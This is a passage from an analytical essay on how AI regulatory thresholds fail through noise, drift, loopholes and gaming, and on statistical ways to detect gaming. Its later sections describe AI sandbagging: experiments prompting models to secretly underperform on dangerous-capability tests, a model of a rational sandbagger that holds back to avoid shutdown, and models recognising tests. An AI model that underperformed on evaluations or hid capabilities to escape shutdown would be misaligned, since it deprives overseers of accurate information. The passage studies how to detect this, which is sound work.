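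Even an exact total of training compute would miss improvements made after training. A model can do more once a developer gives it a web browser, a place to run code or more computing time for each answer. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US one counts the compute used to run a model (inference compute). He also says it is false that training compute determines capability in the most advanced models. That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but Epoch AI still considers pre-training compute a primary driver of capability and expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most.

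Sometimes a newer model uses less training compute than an older one. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If so, a rule that ranked the two by compute would have given more attention to the older and generally weaker model.

This kind of drift moves all models in the same direction and happens without selection, so it isn't regressional, although people often describe it as noise in the proxy. Noise would make some models better and others worse than their compute suggests. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, drift is closest to extremal failure, because developers have moved into a range of methods that the old relation between compute and capability didn't cover. It becomes causal failure if a regulator tries to hold capability down by limiting compute, since capability also has other causes. Neither label fits perfectly, because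 both describe what happens when somebody acts on a proxy, and methods would have improved even without a threshold.

In the running example, with an error of 1, a model exactly at the threshold of 2 has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. If better methods make every model 0.5 more capable without extra compute, that chance rises to 24%, and the share of dangerous models that fall below the threshold rises from 36% to 53%. The noise hasn't changed, but a regulator that carefully measured it the year before would now be relying on the wrong threshold.

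If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a capability that once took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^25. A developer could then stay under the EU's threshold, without trying to, with a model that would originally have been far over it.

### Legal loopholes

Some developers might try to avoid the thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that preserve or increase capability while keeping official training compute down. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and compares the techniques with the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, which was then still in force.

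The simplest way to avoid a threshold is fine-tuning. A developer could improve a model just under the threshold by training it further instead of training a larger one from scratch. The executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raises performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore proposed counting it when it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

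The EU has since closed this loophole for the original developer by counting all of its later training toward the total. But under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. Together they have used 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company is under the threshold and the second has added less than a third of the original compute. It appears that neither would have to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model.

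Pistillo and Villalobos's second technique is model reuse, which includes distillation and related methods that use an existing model to help train a new one. They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and they want regulators to account for that saving. On the largest estimate, a regulator would treat a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP as if it had used 2 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines instead explicitly exclude the compute used to train the existing model.

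In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds parameters to it and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of training compute, and again suggest allowing for the saving. Where the saving falls in that range can determine whether many models cross a threshold. A model expanded with a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to one trained from scratch with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the saving were 20%, which is under the EU's threshold, but with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if it were 76%, which is over it.

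The fourth technique is to use more compute to run the model and less to train it. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can typically replace about 99% of the training compute. For mathematics and programming, the reduction in training compute can be greater, although the compute per answer rises even faster. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider inference compute as well, but this is hard to do before anyone knows how people will use the model.

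This exchange is probably too expensive for a company that serves millions of customers, which would pay the extra cost every time the model answers. Someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a design for a weapon, could afford it. Commercial developers therefore have less reason to use the loophole than one would expect from the numbers, but the gap it leaves in the threshold's protection is more serious.

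Pistillo and Villalobos present these techniques only as potential loopholes. Developers do use them, but they have ordinary commercial reasons to. Meta, for instance, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, and Epoch AI explains that developers generally do this because small models are cheaper and faster. Distillation done to avoid the EU's rules would look the same from outside. Deliberate avoidance of a training threshold is therefore plausible, but I would need better evidence than the popularity of distillation to call avoidance an established practice.

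### Chips designed to fit the rules

Avoidance is much better documented for thresholds on chip performance. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

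Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a processing score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia needed to change only one of these figures, and by November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later adapted its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800. The H100's processing score is about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

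The Bureau rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange and restricted any data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800. It also started using performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies couldn't get around the rule with small but powerful chips. Weaker chips also needed a licence if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

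Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing score of 2,368, 1.3% below 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, so it also fell outside the second test. But it had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than processing speed for running a trained model.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, along with any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speeds. Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges. That summer the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow exports of the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the Bureau issued a rule that lets it consider licences case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200,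 which scores about 15,800, is under both limits. A little over three years earlier, the Bureau had restricted a chip that scored 4,992.

Nvidia was legally complying with the rules, not evading them. Regulators publish limits so that companies know what they may sell, and it would be odd to blame a company for keeping to them. If chips that exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second were harmless, the A800 was the kind of chip the Bureau should have wanted Nvidia to sell.

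The Bureau evidently didn't think so, since it banned the A800 a year later. By Hardt and colleagues' definition of gaming, a company can comply with a rule and game it at the same time. It is more useful to ask how much of the reduction in the measured number also reduced what the regulator cared about. Nvidia cut the A800's data-exchange speed by a third, which made it somewhat worse for training large models on thousands of chips, but left its processing power unchanged. The H20 had about 85% less processing power than the H100, which made it much worse for training, but it was at least as good for running many models.

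The H20 also shows how drift and gaming can combine. Nvidia designed the chip to fit limits on processing power. Running models then became a more important source of capability, partly because of reasoning models, so the same chip, which had been a reasonable compromise, became more useful.

Similarly, a developer close to a training-compute threshold could shorten a run from 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^24 and escape the EU's presumption while losing very little capability. Heim and Koessler are right that large reductions in compute sacrifice capability, but a developer this close to the threshold needs only a small one.

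### How many models will be above the line

The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows as developers spend more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two had used more than 10^26. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81.

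They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train public models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They allowed the share taken by each year's largest model to vary widely. This share is a key uncertainty because one huge run leaves less compute for other models.

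The evidence since then is thin but fits the forecast. Pistillo and Villalobos used Epoch AI's data to count around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. An increase from 20 to 30 in about four months is a rate of roughly 30 a year, which would give about 140 models by the end of 2028 even if it never rose. Reaching the median forecast of 165 by then would take steady growth of about 59% a year, which implies about 65 models by the end of 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. That is the right order of magnitude, but it is an expectation, not a count, and is too vague to distinguish the median from either end of the range.

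The number of models the EU regulates could be quite different from Kumar and Manning's estimates. Some models above 10^25 FLOP will never reach the European market, and some may generate only images or video and fall outside the Act's definition. On the other hand, their data include only well-known models, which probably makes their estimates too low, and they don't count modified versions made by other companies. Their forecast also assumes that developers keep dividing compute between models much as they did before 2024. If more developers train new models with less compute than their previous ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, fewer models will exceed the threshold.

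Kumar and Manning found a much steadier number when they counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new such models each year through 2028. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models of the time, and the Commission expects that level to rise. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the presumption will cover more and more models that are far less advanced than the leading ones, while a distilled or heavily reasoning-trained model that is much closer to them could still fall below it.

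## How to tell the two failures apart

A model may score just under a threshold because it is weak, because it was lucky, or because somebody gamed the test. The score looks the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart we need another measurement, one that would give different results under chance and under gaming.

### Retest on fresh questions

The most direct check is to test the model again on new questions of equal difficulty. If the first score was partly luck, the new one should on average move towards the population mean by the amount the shrinkage formula predicts. If someone gamed the first test in a way that doesn't work on the new questions, the score should move further than that.

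Suppose that in the running example a model scores 1.5 on a benchmark where a high score attracts customers, so its developer has a reason to inflate the score. The model's expected capability is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and its score on a fresh test should also average 1.2. The uncertainty about the model's true capability has a variance of 0.2, and the fresh test's error has a variance of 0.25, so the fresh score has a standard deviation of √0.45, or about 0.67.

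If the model then scores 0.3, the fall of 1.2 is only weak evidence against it. We expected a fall of 0.3, and the other 0.9 is only 1.3 standard deviations. About 9% of honest models with a first score of 1.5 would do at least this badly. Giving the same model more fresh tests helps only to a limited extent, because even an exact measurement of its capability at 0.3 would be only 2 standard deviations below the expected 1.2.

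Testing more models helps much more. If ten independent models each score 1.5 and then average 0.3 on fresh tests, the standard error of that average is 0.67/√10, or about 0.21. The same shortfall of 0.9 is about 4.2 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 tries.

Under a ceiling, gaming makes the first score too low, so the fresh score is higher than predicted. A model with an honest score of 1.58 should average 1.26 on a fresh test. If its developer had lowered the score to 1.58 from 2.08, it should average 1.66. The difference of 0.4 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.67. We would need about 18 such models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, and there may not be that many so close to a threshold.

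A retest can give a false alarm if the new questions are harder than the old ones. All ten models would then do worse together, and the calculation above would wrongly treat their results as ten independent pieces of evidence. Rare, large errors can also cause a false alarm. In the earlier example of a test that occasionally breaks down, a model that scores −4 should average −3.2 on a retest according to the formula, but will average about −0.2, and that gap looks like strong evidence of sandbagging. A retest can also miss gaming. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on duplicates of half a benchmark, its accuracy rose just as much on the other half, so fresh questions in the same style wouldn't have exposed the training.

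A control group shows how much of a drop in scores could come from harder questions on the retest. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe a retest of 117 school classes in Chicago, held three to four weeks after the official exam with a different version of the test. They had looked for classes with suspicious answer sheets, for example because many pupils gave identical blocks of answers, or missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. In reading, classes with both suspicious answers and unusually large gains lost 16.2 points on the retest, more than a typical year's progress. Randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points, with reading and mathematics combined.

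Since Jacob and Levitt had picked the suspected classes partly for their large gains, some of that loss could have been regression to the mean. They therefore also retested classes that had large gains but ordinary answer sheets, and these classes' reading scores rose slightly. Mathematics gives the fairer comparison because the two groups' original gains were similar. In mathematics, the suspected classes lost more than 10 points and the others lost 3.3.

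The Chicago retest used new questions, and trained staff guarded the answer sheets and told pupils that the result wouldn't affect them. Low effort can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because none of the pupils had anything at stake. The tighter supervision probably mattered more than the new questions, since a teacher who alters answers afterwards can do so on any exam. Likewise, a developer that runs both the original test and the retest can weaken its model in the same way each time.

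### Repeat the same test

Averaging several runs of a test reduces random error. In the running example, averaging 25 independent runs would cut its standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1. But if a developer has given the model poor tools, every run will score too low by about the same amount, and averaging won't correct that.

Error that remains after many runs may still be accidental, because some of it comes from the choice of questions, which stays the same from run to run. If that choice accounts for half the error variance in the running example, even unlimited runs would leave a standard deviation of about 0.35. Faulty questions also cause error that repetition can't remove, so repeating runs separates out luck during a run but doesn't distinguish gaming from a badly written test.

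Repeating a test also can't separate ordinary luck from selective reporting in a single case. If a developer ran a test five times and published the lowest score, new runs would average higher, just as they would if the developer had run it once and happened to get a low score. The difference shows only across many models. The reported scores should on average equal the mean of later runs if developers report their only run, but fall 0.58 below it if they report the lowest of five. With ten models and 25 new runs of each, that gap would be about 3.6 standard errors.

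The ten models have to include some that failed, because models that passed by scoring below a ceiling will tend to have had lucky scores even if every developer ran the test only once. Checking only the models that passed would therefore make honest developers look dishonest. A complete log of test runs would be simpler and better evidence, if outsiders could trust it.

### Look for bunching

Random error spreads scores smoothly across a threshold, whereas a developer with close control over its score has a reason to stop just on the favourable side. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a test for the resulting jump in the number of cases. He draws a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which spans the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the bars on each side separately. He then compares the heights of the two curves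 at the threshold:

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

Here f₊ is the height just above the threshold and f₋ the height just below. If nobody manipulates the scores, θ should be zero, apart from sampling error.

McCrary tried this on elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990 and found no significant jump at the point where a candidate wins, as we would expect if nobody can control thousands of secret votes. But when members of the House voted on bills, θ was 0.52, or 6.6 standard errors from zero. Bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two. Members can trade votes, and their leaders can hold back a bill that is likely to lose, so we can't tell from the jump whether anyone changed their vote. Similarly, AI scores could bunch because developers lower them or submit only the models that will pass.

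The test works best if everybody wants to be on the same side of the threshold. If as many people move up across it as move down, the two effects cancel out. This could happen with a general skill such as programming, where a high score attracts customers but may also bring restrictions.

The bigger obstacle in AI is the small number of models. McCrary's simulations used between 1,000 and 50,000 observations, and the test raised false alarms at about the intended rate. If developers in the running example can lower a score by 0.5 and aim exactly at the pass line, about 4.7% of all models will bunch there. With 100 models, we would expect about six scores within 0.1 below the line, noticeably more than the 1.4 expected without gaming. With 30 models, the figures are 1.8 and 0.4, and even without gaming, two or more scores would land there by chance about 7% of the time.

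Finding no significant bunching is therefore weak evidence of honesty, even in fields with more data. Fitzgerald (2024) repeated 45 such tests from 36 published studies and found that more than 44% couldn't rule out a 50% jump at the threshold.

Scores can also bunch without manipulation. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied New York high school exams whose scores used to bunch just above the cutoffs. They used only each pupil's first attempt, because pupils retaking an exam until they pass can create bunching without help from teachers. They also allowed for how the state converted marks into final scores, which made some scores impossible and others unusually common. A benchmark with few questions has the same problem. With 45 tasks, a model can score 48.9% or 51.1% but nothing in between.

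### Compare scores with and without stakes

If a rule causes an error, the error should appear when the rule is introduced. We can compare scores before and after a regulator announces a threshold, or compare developers who have something to gain with those who don't. Random error should be about the same before and after the announcement, and for both groups of developers.

It is better to make both comparisons at once, because scores change over time anyway. Suppose scores on a virology test rise by 2 points after it becomes the basis for a threshold, while scores on a general biology test with no threshold rise by 10. If the two had been rising at the same rate before, the 8-point difference is an estimate of how much developers' response to the rule lowered the virology score. Better training methods would raise both scores, so their effect cancels out.

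Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010, when New York schools marked their own pupils' exams, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that pupils had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools marked the exams, and the manipulation disappeared. Random marking errors would have persisted when different teachers did the marking.

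A density test needs more than one chip, but timing can be informative even for a single case. Nvidia offered the A800 within about a month of the first American export limits, and the chip's design would be hard to explain without those limits.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead if the threshold was a response to an unusual score. A regulator may choose a virology test because a recent model did alarmingly well on it. If that model was partly lucky, the next scores will tend to be lower whether or not anyone games the test. Developers may also hear about a threshold before the announcement, so the "before" scores already include some gaming.

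A developer can also respond to the rule without gaming it. Removing virology papers from the training data, for example, would also produce the missing 8 points. To find out whether the capability is gone, independent testers would have to try to draw it out themselves, with good tools and enough time.

### Remove the cues that reveal the test

A model can deliberately underperform on tests only if it can tell them from ordinary use. Testers can ask it the same questions with and without cues that reveal a test, such as a note naming the evaluation or a description of the consequences of a high score. Random error changes individual answers but not the average, so a consistent difference suggests that the model is reacting to the cues.

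*Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment that adds such a cue. The experimenters tell a model that it would be modified if it scored high on a dangerous-capability test, and that it should therefore secretly underperform on such tests. They also train the model on invented documents to strengthen its belief that it is taking such a test. The experiment measures whether a model would sandbag under those conditions, but doesn't establish that the model has done so on any real test.

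The experiment tests the model with the cue only on questions it answered correctly without the cue, because a model can't hide knowledge it doesn't have. But this selects for lucky answers. Suppose a model always answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, gets another 40 right half the time and never gets the other 20. It will answer about 60 correctly in the first run. If we ask it those 60 again, still without the cue, it will get about 50 right, or 83%. Someone who expected 100% would mistake the 17-point drop for sandbagging. To avoid this, experimenters can rerun the selected questions without the cue and use that result as the baseline.

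Removing cues can also change the task. Once the prompt stops mentioning danger, a model may score higher because it refuses fewer questions, not because it has stopped recognising the test. A model may also recognise a test from the questions alone, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp, and could then underperform equally in both versions. A difference between the scores is therefore more informative than the lack of one.

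### Sandbagging or incompetence

Low scores are especially hard to interpret because we may not know what the model can really do. Psychologists have a similar problem with people who may be faking an impairment, and one of their methods uses multiple-choice questions. A person who knows nothing will get about 10% of ten-option questions right by guessing. If someone does significantly worse than that, they probably know the answers and are avoiding them.

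Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this by telling three small models to underperform on 500 questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score among the twelve combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, so none fell below 10%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, mostly chose options E and F whatever the question. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by about 33 percentage points when it was told to underperform.

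When Cacioli asked the models to choose the least likely option, two of them avoided correct answers, and one of these scored only 2.4% in economics. A score far below chance is therefore good evidence that a model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them, but a normal-looking score is hardly any evidence that it isn't doing so. Larger models might behave differently, but a model can deliberately stay under a 50% threshold by scoring 49%, which doesn't require falling below chance.

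In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) instead work out how a perfectly rational sandbagger would behave and look for that pattern in its scores. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. In a survival bandit, the process can end early if the agent's running total of rewards crosses a limit.

In their version, a model takes T tests, and a higher score means a more dangerous answer. The model wants to do dangerous things, so its reward is the same as its score. If its total reaches a limit h\*, the testers shut it down and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays below the limit, the testers release it, and it can act freely for another T′ steps. The value of its position at any point in the testing is

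expected reward during the remaining tests + (chance of passing) × T′ × μ₁,

where μ₁ is the average reward of its most dangerous action. The longer the model expects to be free, the more it gains by holding back during the tests.

Dyer and colleagues simulated 50 tests with five possible actions, whose average scores ranged from 2.4 to 78.4. With a limit of 1,000, the best strategy was to choose the most dangerous action for the first 5 to 10 tests and then mix in weaker ones. With a limit of 200, the model had to switch to the weakest action sooner and use it more consistently.

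They then compared this sandbagger with an incompetent model that always takes the weakest action. For any sequence of scores, their test calculates

(probability of the scores if the model is incompetent) / (probability if it is sandbagging).

The tester rejects the hypothesis that a model is sandbagging only if the ratio is high enough, so the model stays under suspicion until its scores justify clearing it.

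With a limit of 500, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly, even if the model expected to be free for 10^200 steps. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless once the model expected 100 free steps. A model in that position can gain at most 100 during the tests but about 7,840 afterwards, so it imitates the incompetent one as closely as it can. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same scores could better distinguish these two kinds of model.

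A strict limit also fails many harmless models. From the probabilities that Dyer and colleagues give, I calculate that the incompetent model would stay under 100 in only about 45% of cases, because even its weakest action occasionally produces a dangerous answer. Tightening the limit in this example thus makes a pass less informative about sandbagging. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping a model from learning how strict the limit is, or how long it could act freely after release, so that it takes more risks during the tests.

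These results depend on strong assumptions. The model needs information about the limit, the length of the tests and the odds for each action, and must then find the best strategy. The tester needs the same information, plus a correct description of what an incompetent model would do. A real weak model might be mediocre at everything instead of always giving the weakest possible answer. Dyer and colleagues also note that a capable model could anticipate their test and sandbag in a less detectable way. Their results are more useful as evidence about when detection is possible in principle than as a method for evaluators to use now.

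In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably distinguish language models that other researchers had trained to underperform from harmless ones.

### When extremal and causal failure look the same

Most of these checks compare one set of scores with another, so an evaluator who relies on them can miss a failure in the relation between scores and real harm, or mistake it for noise or gaming.

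Extremal failure can look like gaming. A model that solves nearly every hour-long programming task may do far worse on tasks that take weeks. If testers treat the longer tasks as a fresh version of the same test, the drop will exceed what random error predicts, even though nobody cheated. Checking models with ordinary scores and models whose developers have nothing at stake helps distinguish the two, because in extremal failure the drop grows with the score, whatever the developer's incentives. The drop may still be small enough to be mistaken for random error if the relation between score and ability has only begun to break down.

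Causal failure can also look like gaming. If a regulator orders developers to train their models to refuse questions about viruses, the models will score lower on virology tests but keep the knowledge. The evidence would look the same if the developers had hidden their models' ability, but here they only followed the order.

In other cases, causal failure resembles a loss of reliability. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests on which the same students tend to do well. A teacher trains every student in general test-taking skills, which removes one of the differences between students that had made their scores on the two tests correlate. The scores now correlate less, as they would if the tests had become noisier.

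The same mistake about cause and effect can lead to different failures. Suppose a regulator doesn't realise that test scores depend partly on how much time testers allow. If the regulator does no more than select models by score, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the failure regressional when the extra variation resembles the error it had already assumed, and extremal when the variation has a different shape. If somebody changes the time allowed in order to change the score, the failure is causal or adversarial, depending on who does it. Knowing what the regulator and the developer did can therefore be more useful than another set of scores.

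The table gives the typical signs of each failure.

| Failure | Fresh questions | Many repeated runs | Scores near the threshold | When stakes change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Score moves towards the mean by the predicted amount | Luck within runs averages out | Smooth | No change in error |
| Adversarial | Score moves further than predicted, unless the gaming carries over | A shift remains, but a lucky pick disappears | May bunch | Error changes in the developer's favour |
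| Extremal | Score may hold, while the goal falls short | Gap remains | Usually smooth | Little change at the same score |
| Causal | Score may hold, while the goal hasn't moved | Gap remains | Depends on the intervention | Gap follows the intervention, not the stakes |

None of these signs is conclusive, and several failures may be present at once. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, says the four categories help in designing tests but warns that they don't establish which mechanism caused a particular failure.

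### Are these the right categories?

Researchers don't use the names consistently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a failure regressional when the proxy's correlation with the goal weakens under optimisation. Its example is an AI agent that writes unmaintainable code when pushed hard to make a program fast. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is closer to extremal failure, so the shrinkage formula wouldn't predict how bad the code will be.

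The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure isn't what Goodhart meant. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so the tallest person probably won't be the best player. But very tall people may still play better on average than merely tall ones. If so, height is as good a guide as it was before, and the regularity hasn't collapsed in the way Goodhart described.

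The running example supports this objection. Expected capability rises by 0.8 for each point of score, even among the highest scorers. The correlation between score and capability does fall, from 0.89 across all models to about 0.62 among those that score above 1.58, because selection reduces the variation in scores but not the uncertainty about each model's capability. The post mentions this effect but expresses doubt that the category was meant to describe it.

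I think the objection is right about Goodhart's wording, at least when errors are normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that with heavy-tailed errors, the relation between a score and what it is meant to measure can collapse without any gaming. In either case, a rule-maker who takes selected scores at face value will be wrong, so a guide to AI thresholds should cover regressional failure whatever we call it.

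The same post's writer came to accept the "adversarial" category but thought it covered too much and wanted to divide it further. People may change what they do, as when a tax that jumps from 10% to 15% of all income at a certain level gives those near that level a reason to earn less. They may instead corrupt the information, as when executives who receive bonuses for high earnings falsify the accounts.

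In a reply, Manheim conceded that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He argued that failures involving several parties work through the same mechanisms as failures involving one, but arise from conflicting goals or poor coordination. This is a good reason to keep the category but divide it by mechanism, because the mechanisms need different tests. Repeated runs can expose a developer that publishes its luckiest score. If the testing tools are poor, an independent tester is needed, and if a model recognises tests, the cues that reveal them need to be removed.

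We could also define adversarial failure by whether the error responds to incentives, regardless of whether anyone intended it. This definition is practical because outsiders can't observe intentions, but they can sometimes observe what happens when the stakes change. It also covers a developer that sincerely believes its lowest score was the cleanest run, as long as it wouldn't have believed this if high scores had been better for business. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) found that the frequency of cheating in Chicago responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, which suggests that the response is often large enough to measure.

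The New York exams are a harder case. Teachers there raised scores deliberately, but Dee and colleagues found that school accountability rules, performance pay and graduation rules couldn't explain the extent of the inflation. The share of marginal scores that teachers inflated ranged from 24% in some schools to almost 60% in others. The researchers suggest that an important motive was altruism, the wish to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Someone who had varied only the teachers' pay might have found no response and wrongly concluded that the errors were random.

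To tell the two failures apart, we should ask whether the error would change if the threshold moved or if nothing depended on it. This is better than asking about motives, because if any motive counts as an incentive, including the teachers' concern for their pupils' interests, the definition becomes hard to test. In New York the inflated scores clustered just above the cutoffs, so the errors clearly depended on the threshold, whatever the teachers' reasons. The direction of the change also matters, because higher stakes could lead a developer to test more carefully, which would make the error smaller without favouring anyone.

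This version leaves out systematic errors that have nothing to do with the threshold. A model that routinely refuses some biology questions will score too low whether or not the threshold applies to it. This error is neither random nor adversarial, and a tester who can measure its usual size can correct for it.

Intent still matters if the regulator wants to punish someone. After the Chicago retest, the school authorities opened investigations into 29 classes, because a fall in scores couldn't show who had changed the answers. In at least two schools, the evidence suggested that administrators had changed them, not the classes' own teachers.

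## Recalibration, safety margins and updated thresholds

A rule-maker who knows how scores relate to real capability can allow for errors in the scores. Recalibration means re-estimating that relationship from new data, then correcting the scores or moving the threshold to match.

### Estimating the correction

The running example took the test's reliability of 0.8 as known. To estimate it, a rule-maker would have to measure some models twice, once with the ordinary test, M, and once with a better but more expensive measure of the same capability, Z. If M is a virology quiz, Z might be a trial in which people attempt a real task with the model's help. Suppose that Z = G + F, where the error F is independent of both the true capability G and the test's own error E. The two scores then have only G in common, so Cov(M, Z) = Var(G), and

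r = Cov(M, Z) / Var(M).

This is the slope of the line that best predicts Z from M. Errors in Z make the estimate of r less precise but don't bias it, so Z doesn't have to be perfect.

With 30 models and an error in Z of 0.3, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.09, so an estimate of 0.7 or 0.9 would be unsurprising. For a 5% tolerance, this hardly changes the pass line, which would be 1.65 at a reliability of 0.7 and 1.61 at 0.9, compared with the 1.58 derived earlier. Lower reliability pulls high scores further towards the mean, which raises the line, but it also leaves more uncertainty, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancel out. For a 1% tolerance they don't cancel out, and the line could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.36.

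Thirty pairs is also optimistic. A trial like Anthropic's virus experiment takes experts several days for each model.

Garrabrant advises handling regressional failure by selecting on one proxy and estimating the true value with another. Machine-learning researchers do this when they hold back some of their data for testing. The second proxy is useful only if its errors are independent of the first proxy's errors.

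Suppose a developer has ten snapshots, all with a true capability of 2, and picks the one with the lowest score. That score will average 1.23. A second test with independent errors will average 2.00 for the chosen snapshot, which shows that the first score was too low. If half of the error variance is common to both tests, perhaps because the same faulty software runs them, the second score will average 1.62, just above the pass line. If the errors are identical, it will average 1.23 again and seem to confirm the first score.

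The second score also must not influence which snapshot the developer selects. A developer that looks at both scores before choosing has selected on a combined proxy and needs a third measure to correct for that.

### The costs of a miss and a false alarm

Once we have corrected the scores, we still have to decide how much risk to accept. Let C_M be the cost of a miss, which means letting a dangerous model pass, and C_F the cost of a false alarm, which means restricting a harmless one. If a model has a probability p of being dangerous, passing it costs p × C_M on average and restricting it costs (1 − p) × C_F. Passing it is cheaper when

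p < C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Accepting a 5% chance of danger therefore means judging a miss to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows how the pass line in the running example changes with this ratio.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Pass line | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 60% | 0.4% |
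| 4 | 20% | 2.03 | 29% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.78 | 16% | 3.7% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.58 | 9% | 5.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.20 | 2% | 12% |

If stopping a harmless model is as bad as passing a dangerous one, the pass line is above the danger level of 2, because most models that score a little over 2 are harmless models whose scores were too high. Lowering the line to 1.20 catches nearly all the dangerous models, but about 84% of the models it stops are harmless.

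False alarms harm legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and could slow or stop users' tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. If a model didn't need such safeguards, its users would face these disruptions needlessly.

A false alarm does less harm if it leads only to another test, or if the developer can reverse its effects, so a lower pass line is justified in those cases. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards for models above a compute threshold, provided that developers may remove them if they turn out to be unnecessary. EU law works somewhat like this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end once the Commission accepts a developer's argument that its model poses no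 systemic risk.

### How developers treat uncertain cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI defines these levels in words rather than as test scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition of High for cybersecurity, which covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model can qualify, for example, by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Nobody can measure "reasonably" on a scale, so test results can inform OpenAI's decision but can't determine it.

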